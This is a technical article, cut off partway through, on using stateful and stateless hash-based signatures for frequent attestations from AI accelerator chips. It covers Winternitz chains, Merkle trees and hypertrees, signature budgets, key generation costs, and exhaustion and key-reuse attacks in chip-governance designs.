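# Hash-based signatures for frequent chip attestations: signature budgets, state management and the cost of stateless signing

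## What a chip signs, and how hash-based signatures work

A hash-based signature is a digital signature whose security depends only on a cryptographic hash function. Such a function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and hasn't been altered since. Cryptographers expect hash-based signatures to withstand quantum computers, which would break the signatures that most devices use today.

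Manufacturers already use hash-based signatures for firmware, signing occasional releases on well-guarded equipment. A chip that signs reports about itself, however, works unattended and may sit in a building whose owner would gain from forging those reports. It may also sign very often. An AI accelerator (a processor specialised for training and running AI models) that signs a short usage report every minute for five years makes 60 × 24 × 365 × 5 = 2,628,000 signatures. Some hash-based schemes allow each key only a fixed number of signatures and become insecure if the signer loses count. The others need no count, but their signatures are large and slow to make.

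### The attestation exchange

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity, firmware, configuration or usage. An outside party, called the verifier, checks the statement. The verifier may be the operator of a data centre, the chip's manufacturer or a regulator. Much of the statement consists of measurements, which are hashes of the code the chip has loaded. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes how a device gathers these measurements at start-up. Starting with a small program in read-only memory, each piece of code hashes the next before handing over control, and the device records the hashes in a protected store.

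Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures*, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), set out what happens when a verifier asks for a report:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that nobody could guess, and sends it to the chip. It can add a list of the claims it wants and name the key that should sign them.
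2. The chip collects those claims, among them its measurements.
3. The chip signs the claims and the nonce together and returns the result, sometimes with an event log that explains how the measurements came about.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key. To be sure that the key belongs to a genuine chip, it also checks a chain of certificates that ends at a key it already trusts, usually the manufacturer's.
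5. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, compares the claims with reference values such as the hash of the approved firmware, and decides by its own policy whether to accept the chip.

Without the nonce, someone who had taken over the chip could answer every request by replaying a report from before the takeover. The certificates are signatures too. In a common arrangement, the manufacturer certifies a long-lived device key, the device key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the routine reports. An attacker who can forge any link in this chain can substitute their own key, so every signature in it has to resist quantum computers.

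In this exchange, the verifier decides when the chip signs. A heartbeat is an attestation that the chip sends at regular intervals without waiting for a request, so a missing one is noticeable. This matters when a key can produce only a limited number of signatures, because the schedule fixes the number of heartbeats in advance, while any number of requests can arrive.

Heartbeats also need a different proof of freshness, since no nonce arrives before each one. Birkholz and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a trusted third party regularly issues signed timestamps to chips and verifiers, and the chip includes the latest one in each report. This proves that the chip made the report after the timestamp was issued. Because timestamps take time to spread, old and new ones circulate together, so the protocol has to set an expiry time and a grace period. These limit how precisely a verifier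 can date a heartbeat. Alternatively, the verifier subscribes by sending a single nonce, and the chip binds its reports to that nonce until a new one arrives. After the first full report, the chip may send only what has changed, but it has to include changes that have since been undone.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose such reports for AI chips under the name flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in *Part II*, the technical volume of a study for the British research agency ARIA. A small auditable processor, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or reacts to it, would monitor the accelerator and sign a certificate that the owner had followed a rule, such as a cap on the computation used for one model. The owner could show the certificate to a regulator or treaty partner without disclosing the workload. To expose tampering, they suggest that each accelerator frequently send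 an "all OK" signal and that someone investigate any accelerator whose signal doesn't arrive on time. They name no interval, so one signal a minute is an assumption, chosen to be demanding. They would also like the signatures to be quantum-secure.

### Why quantum computers break RSA and spare hash functions

RSA signatures are safe only as long as nobody can factor very large integers, and elliptic-curve signatures only as long as nobody can solve a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, solves both efficiently on a large quantum computer. Preuß Mattsson, Smeets and Thormarker (2021), in *Quantum-Resistant Cryptography*, estimate that such a break would take hours, because attacking an RSA key takes about as much computation as one RSA signing operation on quantum hardware. The attacker then has the private key and can sign any report in the chip's name. Hash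 functions lack the mathematical structure that Shor's algorithm exploits. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, a search that needs roughly the square root of the usual number of tries. Finding an input for a given 32-byte hash would take about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. D'Onghia and Lioy therefore count the security level against such searches as halved, and recommend longer hashes for measurements. Preuß Mattsson and colleagues consider hash functions essentially unaffected, since Grover's algorithm would run for many billions of years on a machine that finishes Shor's in hours. The two assessments measure the attacker's work differently, but a 32-byte hash keeps a wide security margin under both.

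Chips have long service lives, so the quantum threat is more pressing than today's quantum hardware might suggest. An accelerator that ships with an RSA key fixed in its circuits remains exposed to any quantum computer built while it is in use. A further reason to hurry came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies moved their own migration to post-quantum cryptography up to the first half of 2027.

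### A one-time key made of hash chains

The smallest building block signs a single digit. Let F be a hash function, and let the digit be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The signer picks a random secret s and applies F three times, which gives a chain of four values: s, F(s), F(F(s)) and F(F(F(s))). The signer publishes the last value. To sign the digit 1, the signer reveals F(s), the value one step along the chain. The verifier applies F twice more and checks that the result equals the public value. Nobody else could have produced F(s) from the public value, because that would mean running F backwards.

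The chain still lets a forger raise a signed digit, though not lower it. Anyone who has seen F(s), the signature on the digit 1, can hash it once more to get a valid signature on the digit 2.

A checksum closes this gap. The signer subtracts each message digit from the maximum digit, adds up the differences, and signs the total with additional chains. Suppose the message consists of the base-4 digits 1 and 2. The maximum digit is 3, so the differences are 2 and 1 and the checksum is 3. The checksum of a two-digit message can be as high as 6, so it is written with two base-4 digits, here 0 and 3.

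| Chain | Digit | Value in the signature | Hashes left for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, first digit | 1 | F(s₁) | 2 |
| Message, second digit | 2 | F(F(s₂)) | 1 |
| Checksum, first digit | 0 | s₃ | 3 |
| Checksum, second digit | 3 | F(F(F(s₄))) | 0 |

A forger who raises the first message digit from 1 to 3 lowers the checksum from 3 to 1. The forger then needs the value at position 1 of the last chain but has only the value at position 3. The checksum blocks this forgery for messages of any length, because raising a message digit always lowers the checksum, and lowering a number always lowers at least one of its digits.

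These four chains form a one-time key for a scheme called a Winternitz one-time signature. The private key is the four secrets, and the public key is a single hash of the four chain ends. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) uses the same design with digits from 0 to 15, so each chain is 15 steps long. A 32-byte message then has 64 digits, and the checksum adds 3 more, for 67 chains and a signature of 67 × 32 = 2,144 bytes. The signer and verifier split the 15 steps on each chain, making 1,005 hash calls between them. Larger digits mean fewer chains and a shorter signature, but more hashing. To sign a report of any size, the signer first hashes it down to 32 bytes.

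A one-time key can safely sign only one message. Each signature exposes one value from every chain. A second signature on a different message exposes other values, and an outsider can combine the two signatures to forge another.

### From one key to many: Merkle trees and hypertrees

The accelerator that sends a heartbeat every minute would need 2,628,000 one-time keys. If it published the public keys as a list, at 32 bytes each, the verifier would have to obtain and store about 84 megabytes for every chip. A Merkle tree replaces the list with one hash. NIST's example uses eight one-time public keys, labelled K0 to K7 here. The signer hashes neighbouring keys together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains.

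```
                      root
               /                \
           N03                    N47
         /     \                /     \
      N01       N23          N45       N67
      / \       / \          / \       / \
    K0   K1   K2   K3      K4   K5   K6   K7
```

N23 is the hash of K2 and K3, N03 is the hash of N01 and N23, and so on up to the root, which is the chip's public key. The root commits the chip to all eight keys, because nobody can feasibly find a different key that leads to the same root.

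Suppose the chip signs a heartbeat with the third key, K2. The signature has three parts:

- the position of the key, here 2;
- the one-time signature, which is 67 values of 32 bytes;
- the authentication path, which is the neighbour at each level on the way up: K3, N01 and N47.

The verifier does not receive K2, so it runs each of the 67 chains from the value in the signature to the end, taking the number of steps the message requires, and hashes the ends together. If the signature is genuine, the result is K2. The verifier then hashes this result with K3 to get N23, hashes N01 with N23 to get N03, and hashes N03 with N47 to get the root. The position determines whether the neighbour goes on the left or the right at each level. If the computed root equals the chip's public key, the verifier accepts. Changing a single bit of the heartbeat changes the digits, so the chains stop at the wrong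 values and the verifier computes a different root.

Apart from the position number, this signature takes (67 + 3) × 32 = 2,240 bytes. Each further level doubles the number of keys and adds only 32 bytes to the signature, so verifiers can handle very tall trees. Tall trees are harder for the signer, which must compute every leaf to find the root. At 1,005 chain steps per leaf, a tree of 2²⁰ leaves, about a million, takes over a billion hash calls before the chip can sign anything.

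Hypertrees reduce that initial computation by stacking trees. Each one-time key in an upper tree signs the root of a lower tree, and the trees in the bottom layer sign the messages. Two layers of eight-leaf trees allow 8 × 8 = 64 signatures. Before its first signature, the chip computes only the top tree and one lower tree, which takes 16 one-time keys instead of 64. It builds the other lower trees when it needs them. Signatures are longer, because each contains one tree signature on the message and another on the root of the lower tree. Together these take 4,480 bytes, while a signature from a single 64-leaf tree would take 2,336. The verifier recomputes the lower root from the message and its signature, treats that root as the message for the top tree, and compares the resulting top root with the public key.

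In either design, the chip can derive every secret value from one short random seed as needed, so it doesn't have to store its keys. In the scheme that NIST specifies, each hash call in the trees and chains also takes an address that encodes its position, which prevents an attacker from testing the same guesses against many positions at once.

### With a counter or without one

All the hash-based standards share these parts. They divide over how the signer chooses the next key.

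LMS (Leighton-Micali Signature) and XMSS (eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme) use the leaves of the tree to sign messages directly. The signer usually takes the leaves in order, starting at leaf 0, and tracks its position with a counter. The layered versions of these schemes are HSS and XMSS^MT. *Hash-Based Signatures* (Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026), an IETF guide to running such schemes, separates the private key from the state. The private key is the seed, which never changes. The state is the record of used one-time keys, and the device must update it for every signature before releasing that signature. Once all the leaves are used, the key can't sign any more messages. If a power failure or an attacker sets the counter back, the chip will reuse a leaf, and its signatures will no longer be reliable proof.

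D'Onghia and Lioy point out that in firmware signing, the party that signs the software keeps the state and the device only verifies. In attestation the chip is the signer, so it has to keep the counter itself.

SLH-DSA, the stateless hash-based digital signature algorithm, needs no counter. NIST derived it from SPHINCS+, an earlier design. It keeps the hypertree, but each bottom leaf signs the public key of a few-time key instead of a message. A few-time key is a different kind of hash-based key that can safely sign a small number of messages. To sign a heartbeat, the chip hashes it with a value that outsiders cannot predict. Part of the digest selects a few-time key, and that key signs the rest.

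A few-time key consists of several small Merkle trees with secret values as their leaves. The message digest picks one leaf from each tree, and the signature reveals those leaves with their authentication paths. To forge a signature, an attacker needs a message whose digest picks only leaves that earlier signatures revealed. After one or two signatures, so few leaves have been revealed that finding such a message is infeasible, but the risk grows as the same key signs more messages.

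Two signatures rarely use the same key, because an SLH-DSA key pair contains between 2⁶³ and 2⁶⁸ few-time keys, depending on the parameter set. If the accelerator spreads its 2,628,000 heartbeats at random over 2⁶³ keys, the chance that any two use the same key is about 4 in 10 million. Even that would be harmless, because a few-time key can safely be used twice. The chip therefore doesn't need to record which keys it has used.

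The one-time keys higher up in the hypertree sign repeatedly, which LMS and XMSS have to avoid. This is safe here because the seed determines the whole structure, so each key always signs the same value, either the root of one particular tree or the public key of one particular few-time key, and repeating an identical signature reveals nothing new.

No chip could compute all 2⁶³ keys, so it computes only the ones it needs for each signature. The keys can be arranged in seven layers of trees with 512 leaves each. For every signature, the chip rebuilds the seven trees on the path from the chosen key to the root. This makes signing slow, and the signature is large because it contains seven tree signatures.

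Wiggers and colleagues advise most applications to use a stateless scheme, especially those that may produce unlimited signatures. They reserve LMS and XMSS for cases where the alternatives are too slow or their code or signatures are too large, and where the signing environment is under very tight control, which they think will often require purpose-built hardware. An attesting chip fits part of this description well because it is dedicated hardware and a heartbeat schedule fixes the number of signatures in advance. Tight control is more doubtful when the chip sits in the data centre of the party it reports on.

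### The lattice alternative, and the standards

A designer who can accept a different mathematical assumption has a third choice, ML-DSA (the module-lattice-based digital signature algorithm), which needs no counter and signs quickly. Its security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions; one such problem is to find a secret hidden in a system of linear equations with small random errors. D'Onghia and Lioy list its signatures at 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, about the size of the tree signatures above, and its public keys at 1,312 to 2,592 bytes, compared with 32 to 64 bytes for the hash-based schemes. They still prefer hash-based schemes for verifying firmware because cryptographers have studied lattice problems for less time.

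That reservation gained some weight in November 2026, when Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm against certain module-lattice problems. Its running time grows far more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the new attack needs vastly more computation at the sizes ML-DSA uses than the best older attacks, which are already far out of reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. These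 findings are no reason to avoid ML-DSA in a device whose signature scheme can be replaced by an update, but for a chip without that option, a scheme that needs only a sound hash function is the more cautious choice.

The IETF specifies the schemes in numbered RFCs ("requests for comments"), and NIST specifies them in Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) and Special Publications (SP).

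| Scheme | Specification | Counter | Security rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS and HSS | RFC 8554, NIST SP 800-208 | required | hash function |
| XMSS and XMSS^MT | RFC 8391, NIST SP 800-208 | required | hash function |
| SLH-DSA | FIPS 205 | none | hash function |
| ML-DSA | FIPS 204 | none | module-lattice problems |

FIPS 205 uses the name "XMSS" for the trees inside SLH-DSA, but those trees differ from the XMSS of RFC 8391 and SP 800-208, and NIST does not approve them as a signature scheme on their own.

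## Counting the signatures a chip will need and choosing the tree

The designer of a chip that signs with LMS or XMSS has to choose the number of leaves in advance, because nobody can add leaves to a tree once its root has become the public key. The choice starts from an estimate of every signature the chip will make in its service life:

N = (r × d + t + c + l) × (1 + m)

- r is the number of reports per day, counting answers to verifiers' requests as well as heartbeats.
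- d is the number of days in service.
- t is the number of retries that need a new signature.
- c is the number of certificates that the same key signs for other keys.
- l is the number of one-time keys lost at resets, since a chip that marks keys as used in blocks forfeits the rest of a block when it restarts.
- m is a reserve, as a fraction of the total, for a longer service life or unplanned requests.

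A retry counts as another signature only if the chip signs something new, such as a report with a later timestamp. If the network drops a heartbeat, the chip can resend the stored signature without using another leaf.

Suppose 2% of reports need a second signature, the key signs one certificate a month, and the chip restarts once a week, losing up to an hour's worth of keys each time. With a 25% reserve, the accelerator that sends a heartbeat every minute for five years needs (2,628,000 + 52,560 + 60 + 15,600) × 1.25 = 3,370,275 signatures.

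| Reporting rate | Reports in five years | With these allowances | Leaves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 43,800 | 56,245 | 2¹⁶ |
| Every minute | 2,628,000 | 3,370,275 | 2²² |
| Every second | 157,680,000 | 202,212,075 | 2²⁸ |

The allowances are only illustrative. They add about 28% to the total at each reporting rate, which isn't enough to require a taller tree in any of the three cases. But going from hourly reports to one a minute multiplies the total by 60, which requires six more levels. The designer should therefore settle the reporting rate first.

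### What reporting rates the proposals state

Proposals for governing AI chips give little help with that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five include reporting of compute usage, and four include on-chip verification mechanisms. The comparison groups these policies by purpose and covers the facility size at which they would stop working, but not how often a chip would report.

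*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses verifiable reports of workload size and operating hours. O'Gara and colleagues propose taking the measurements with secure meters, counters that the user cannot reset. They list what the meters should count, including arithmetic operations and data sent off the chip, but set no reporting interval. Petrie and Aarne's "all OK" signal has no stated interval either.

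US legislation is no more specific. The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence act in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. The March 2026 text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), calls for "periodic" on-site audits without specifying an interval.

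Location checks come closest to having a schedule. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), servers at known places time a chip's answers to cryptographic challenges. A quick answer proves that the chip is nearby, because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The study's requirements for chips and servers include no timetable. In an outline of the same scheme, which has the same title but no named author, each server typically times 20 round trips and keeps the shortest. The system compares measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip.

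In that outline, the chip proves its identity when it opens an encrypted connection to a server, so one signature per connection should be enough. Assuming five servers and one check a day, the chip would make 9,125 signatures in five years. If it signed all 20 replies to each server, it would make 182,500, and the signing time would distort the measurement. *LMS Hash-Based Signatures* (McGrew, 2019), the LMS specification, reports about 4 milliseconds per signature on a server processor. Half of that would count as one-way travel time, so the chip would appear 400 kilometres farther away than it is.

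Monitoring products and software designs suggest that high rates are plausible. NVIDIA's managed service, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program on the host computer to stream measurements continuously from data-centre GPUs, and an attestation service to check the GPUs' integrity. But streaming does not require a signature on every measurement. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents on supercomputers that does sign its evidence, once a second by default. That monitor is software, not part of a chip, but it is a reason to include one report a second in the estimates. None of the governance proposals covered here confirms or rules out one report a minute.

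### How long one tree lasts

Dividing the number of leaves by the reporting rate gives the life of a single tree. These figures count reports only, with no allowances.

| Leaves | One report an hour | One a minute | One a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁰ | 43 days | 17 hours | 17 minutes |
| 2¹⁵ | 3.7 years | 23 days | 9 hours |
| 2²⁰ | 120 years | 2 years | 12 days |
| 2²⁵ | 3,800 years | 64 years | 13 months |

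The standards limit a single LMS tree to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 levels and a single XMSS tree to 10, 16 or 20. For hourly reports over five years, an XMSS tree with 2¹⁶ leaves is enough, while LMS requires a tree with 2²⁰. The accelerator with a heartbeat every minute would use up 2²⁰ leaves in 728 days. It needs the LMS tree with 2²⁵ leaves, since XMSS has no single tree of that size. At one report a second, no single tree in either scheme lasts five years.

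Frequent attestation exhausts stateful keys built from small trees, and at one report a second it exhausts any key built from a single tree, but it does not exhaust layered keys. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (Romansky, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2025) lists two-layer LMS keys that can make up to 2⁴⁰ signatures and XMSS^MT keys that can make up to 2⁶⁰. At one report a second, 2⁴⁰ signatures last almost 35,000 years. McGrew estimates that a key with 2⁴⁰ signatures would last about 34 years at a thousand signatures a second, a rate he does not expect any signer to sustain.

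With a layered key, the burden of frequent reporting comes from the work each signature requires, not from the total number of signatures. *AMORT-V1* (2026), an attestation design for industrial controllers, notes that devices that produce evidence repeatedly must spend signing time on every report and, with LMS or XMSS, also update the permanent record of used keys.

### What a larger budget costs

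For a single LMS tree, the length of a signature in bytes is

16 + n × (p + 1 + h)

where n is the length of a hash in bytes, p is the number of chains in a one-time key and h is the height of the tree. The 16 bytes hold the leaf position and some format codes. The p chain values and the h hashes of the authentication path take n bytes each. The remaining n bytes are a random value that the signer hashes together with the message.

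The number of chains depends on the setting w, the number of bits in each digit. The 67-chain key described earlier has w = 4. With w = 8, the digits run from 0 to 255, and a 32-byte hash needs only 34 chains, but each has 255 steps. A tree with 2²⁵ leaves therefore gives signatures of 16 + 32 × (34 + 1 + 25) = 1,936 bytes with w = 8, compared with 2,992 bytes with w = 4.

A taller tree adds little to signature length. Going from 2²⁰ leaves to 2²⁵ allows 32 times as many signatures and makes each one 160 bytes, or 9%, longer. This agrees with Wiggers and colleagues, who estimate that providing spare signatures adds 2% to 12% to signature length.

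Taller trees make key generation much slower. With w = 8, each leaf takes 34 × 255 = 8,670 chain steps, so 2²⁵ leaves take about 2.9 × 10¹¹ hashes. McGrew measured an hour and a half for this on a 3.3 GHz server processor with several threads. At a million hashes a second, a small security processor would need more than three days. Setting w to 4 reduces the total to 3.4 × 10¹⁰ hashes, which would still take over nine hours at that speed.

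A manufacturer can hardly keep each chip on the production line for that long. Generating the key on a fast server and copying it into the chip would avoid the wait, but NIST's rules for LMS and XMSS forbid a cryptographic module from exporting its private key. Copying would also mean that another party had held the key, which weakens any claim that only the chip could have signed.

This is the main reason to use layers. With a top tree of 2¹⁵ leaves and lower trees of 2¹⁰, the key can still make 2²⁵ signatures. On McGrew's server, key generation drops from an hour and a half to six seconds, and the slow security processor would finish in about five minutes. In exchange, signatures get longer. Counting the public key of the lower tree, which each signature must include, every added layer costs

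36 + n × (p + 2 + h)

bytes, where h is now the height of the added tree. For lower trees with 2¹⁰ leaves, this comes to 1,508 bytes.

The table applies both formulas to LMS with w = 8. The times are McGrew's and refer to 32-byte hashes.

| Tree heights | Signatures available | Size, 32-byte hashes | Size, 24-byte hashes | Key generation on a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2²⁰ | 1,776 bytes | 1,144 bytes | 3 minutes |
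| 25 | 2²⁵ | 1,936 bytes | 1,264 bytes | 1.5 hours |
| 15 and 10 | 2²⁵ | 3,124 bytes | 1,972 bytes | 6 seconds |
| 15 and 15 | 2³⁰ | 3,284 bytes | 2,092 bytes | 6 seconds |
| 20 and 15 | 2³⁵ | 3,444 bytes | 2,212 bytes | 3 minutes |

McGrew's figures for two-layer signatures are 48 bytes higher than those given here, which follow from the signature format and match the later specification that introduced the 24-byte hashes. A designer sizing buffers should therefore compute the length from the format.

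With layers, the chip also has to build some trees while it is in service. With heights 15 and 10, the accelerator fills a lower tree every 1,024 heartbeats, or about every 17 hours, and then needs a new one. Building it takes 8.9 million hashes, or about nine seconds at a million hashes a second. The chip should do this in the background before the old tree is full, or the next heartbeat will be late. The top tree never changes, so the chip can store parts of it instead of recomputing them. McGrew similarly suggests a short bottom tree, because nearly all the work of updating the authentication path happens there.

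XMSS^MT signatures grow quickly as layers are added. For a key that uses 32-byte hashes and can sign 2⁴⁰ times, Romansky and colleagues give signature sizes of 5.47 KB with two layers, 9.66 KB with four and 18.04 KB with eight. The two-layer version is the smallest 32-byte option they list with enough signatures for the accelerator. Its signatures are about 80% longer than those of the two-layer LMS key above, partly because XMSS uses 4-bit digits.

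### Verification and shorter hashes

Romansky and colleagues also measured verification time. They ran each parameter set 1,000 times on one x86 computer with liboqs, an open-source library of post-quantum schemes, and converted the average time to processor cycles. They did not time signing or key generation, the measurements most relevant to an attesting chip, because they had firmware updates in mind, where a central server signs and many devices verify.

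The results do help estimate verification time. Tree height made little difference. A single LMS tree took 0.70 to 0.75 million cycles with w = 4, at every height tested, and 5.6 to 6.8 million with w = 8. Two-layer keys with w = 8 took 11.5 to 28.2 million, and the largest of them was the fastest. All these two-layer keys need roughly the same number of hashes, so the spread probably comes from the measurement rather than the trees. XMSS with 2²⁰ leaves and SHA-256 took 4.6 million cycles.

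A verifier can handle any of these. If it monitors 100,000 accelerators that each send a heartbeat every minute, signed with the 15-and-10 LMS key, the signatures arrive at about 5 megabytes a second. At the measured 15.4 million cycles per signature, verifying them would occupy about nine 3 GHz processor cores. Archiving is a larger burden. Over five years, the signatures would take up 8.2 gigabytes for each accelerator and about 820 terabytes for all 100,000. These figures would be about 60 times higher at one report a second, and that is a stronger reason to avoid that rate than the number of leaves it would need.

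The library failed to run three LMS parameter sets, so they have no timings. One is the tree with 2²⁵ leaves and w = 8, which would give the accelerator its shortest single-tree signatures with 32-byte hashes. A designer who wants to use this tree should check early that the available software supports it.

Using shorter hashes is the simplest way to shrink signatures. *Additional Parameter Sets for HSS/LMS Hash-Based Signatures* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2025; RFC 9858) defines versions of LMS that cut each hash from 32 bytes to 24. This shortens the signature because every value in it is smaller and the signer has fewer digits to sign. With w = 8, the number of chains falls from 34 to 26. Signatures shrink by 35% to 40%, and with SHA-256 the computation falls by about 20%. For the accelerator's two-layer key, the five-year total drops from 8.2 to 5.2 gigabytes.

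The shorter hash reduces the security margin. Without a quantum computer, a forger would need close to 2¹⁹² hashes. Grover's algorithm lowers that to about 2⁹⁶ in theory, but the forger would have to run them one after another, which would take far too long. Splitting the search among many quantum computers would take less time but require more hashes in total. If each machine could run only 2⁶⁴ steps, the attack would take 2¹²⁸ hashes in all. Fluhrer and Dang consider this sufficient for most uses, and it seems sufficient for heartbeats with a service life of five years. RFC 9858 also defines versions at both lengths that use a different hash function, SHAKE256. The sizes and expected security are the same, so the choice depends on which hash circuit the chip already has.

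For the accelerator, the two-layer LMS key with heights 15 and 10, w = 8 and 24-byte hashes is a reasonable starting point. It covers ten times the estimated demand, and the chip can generate it within minutes. If the chip has a fast hash circuit, the designer could use the single tree with 2²⁵ leaves instead and save another 708 bytes per report.

### When the authority signs

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design in which AI chips verify signatures instead of producing them. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block generates a random nonce and disables a piece of essential logic, such as part of the chip's data routing, unless it receives a licence for that nonce. The authority that approves the chip's use signs the licences. The chips therefore need no counter of one-time keys, but the authority must produce an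 enormous number of signatures.

Petrie estimates this total to show that nonces will not repeat. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years of 365 days, and reports about 36 × 10¹², but those factors give 3.65 × 10¹². With 10,000 blocks per chip, which he uses to estimate the chip area, the total would be 36.5 × 10¹². His conclusion holds with either total, since the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches an earlier one is around 10⁻²⁶ or 10⁻²⁵.

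His main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, but he wants some blocks to resist quantum computers. If the authority signed all the licences with one stateful hash-based key, 2⁴⁰ signatures would last about 550 days at two billion licences a day. A budget of 2⁶⁰ would be ample, but the smallest XMSS^MT signatures for it take 8.2 KB in the benchmark with 32-byte hashes, so the authority would send out about 17 terabytes of signatures a day. It would also have to make about 23,000 signatures a second, which would occupy about 93 processor cores at McGrew's 4 milliseconds per signature.

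Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. This also solves the budget problem. A batch of 10,000 chips needs 3.65 × 10¹⁰ licences in five years, well within the 2⁴⁰ signatures that a two-layer LMS key can produce. His advice to keep several backups of each key is harder to follow with a stateful scheme, because a restored backup may contain an old counter.

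### Exhaustion as an attack

The blocks in Petrie's design start with no allowance each time the chip powers on, so every restart brings thousands of new licence requests. An owner who restarted chips all day could use up the authority's signatures. Similarly, if an attesting chip answers requests from anyone, any requester can use up the chip's own signature budget.

Such an attack can go only as fast as the chip signs. A chip that takes 4 milliseconds per signature and answers every request makes 250 signatures a second. Many on-chip processors would be slower, which would slow the attack.

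| Signatures available | Lifetime at one heartbeat a minute | Lifetime under constant requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 2 years | 70 minutes |
| 2²⁵ | 64 years | 37 hours |
| 2³⁰ | 2,000 years | 50 days |
| 2⁴⁰ | 2 million years | 139 years |

A key with 2⁴⁰ signatures gives protection here that a 25% reserve, or even the tenfold margin of a 2²⁵ key, does not, because the chip cannot sign fast enough to use it up. With two layers of height 20 and 32-byte hashes, its signatures take 3,604 bytes, only 480 more than those of the 2²⁵ key with heights 15 and 10. But the chip would have to build trees with a million leaves, each taking two and a half hours at a million hashes a second. Where that is acceptable, a larger key is the simplest defence. Otherwise the protocol has to control who can make the chip sign.

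The chip can keep strangers from using up its leaves by authenticating requests. The verifier attaches a signature or a MAC (a short tag computed with a secret key it shares with the chip), and the chip checks this before using a leaf. The request also needs a number or timestamp that the chip accepts only once, or an attacker could record a genuine request and send it repeatedly. Authentication does not help if an authorised verifier has a software fault, or if the chip's owner is entitled to attestations and asks for too many.

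A rate limit covers those cases. Spread evenly over five years, 2²⁵ signatures allow 18,385 a day. The accelerator can reserve 1,440 of them for heartbeats and use at most 16,945 for everything else. If a flood of requests uses those up, the accelerator can't answer any more until the next day, but the heartbeats continue. Wiggers and colleagues describe a stricter version in which each period has its own set of one-time keys and unused ones expire. Either limit depends on a trustworthy clock, since an attacker who can move the clock forward gets the next day's allowance early. Petrie and Aarne already require a reliable clock in their monitoring processor, for rules that depend on time.

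The verifier can watch the budget too, because every signature contains the position of its leaf. If the chip sends only heartbeats, the position should advance by about 1,440 a day. A faster advance means someone else is requesting signatures or the chip keeps restarting and losing keys.

Wiggers and colleagues also recommend a warning when a set number of signatures remains, which users must explicitly acknowledge and cannot easily skip. In a managed data centre, the warning can go to the operator. The threshold should reflect how long a replacement takes. If it takes 90 days, the accelerator should give the warning with at least 129,600 signatures left. At 250 signatures a second, those would run out in under nine minutes, so the operator also needs a second alarm for unusually fast use.

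Once the chip has used the last leaf, McGrew's specification forbids any further signature, and a counter that wrapped around to leaf 0 would reuse one-time keys. It is less obvious whether the rest of the accelerator should keep working. If it shuts down, anyone who can flood it with requests can disable it. If it keeps working and the verifier accepts an exhausted key as a reason for missing attestations, the owner can flood it on purpose to escape monitoring.

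It is better to replace the key before this happens. The chip generates a new attestation key, and its device key signs a certificate for it. A device key with only 2¹⁰ leaves could certify 1,024 successors. The accelerator could use single trees with 2¹⁵ leaves from the start, replacing them every 23 days and using 81 in five years. A verifier that stored each certificate would receive 1,616 bytes per heartbeat, about half the size of the two-layer signature with the same 32-byte hashes.

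Wiggers and colleagues object that key rotation moves the problem into certificate handling, and that it fails if no working key remains to endorse the next one. Many devices cannot change their keys at all. Manufacturers can prepare for this by generating spare keys and having verifiers accept any of them, but this requires storing more public keys.

Whatever the arrangement, the chip should reserve its last few leaves to sign a successor key or, if it can't, a notice that the current key has run out. The verifier can then tell an exhausted chip from an unplugged one and investigate why a supply meant to last 64 years ran out.

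## What happens when a one-time key signs twice

If a chip's counter goes backwards, the chip signs again with one-time keys it has already used, and those signatures still pass verification. Anyone who holds two signatures from the same key can usually use them to forge a third, on a report the chip never made. Running out of leaves is easier to detect, because the chip stops signing and the verifier detects the missing heartbeats.

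### A forgery with small numbers

In the first example, the four-chain key's signature on the digits 1 and 2 reveals the chain values at positions 1, 2, 0 and 3, the last two for the checksum. Suppose the chip then loses its count of used keys and signs a second report, with the digits 3 and 1, using the same key. The checksum is 0 + 2 = 2, so the second signature reveals the values at positions 3, 1, 0 and 2.

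Anyone can move forward along a chain by hashing, so only the earlier of the two positions matters.

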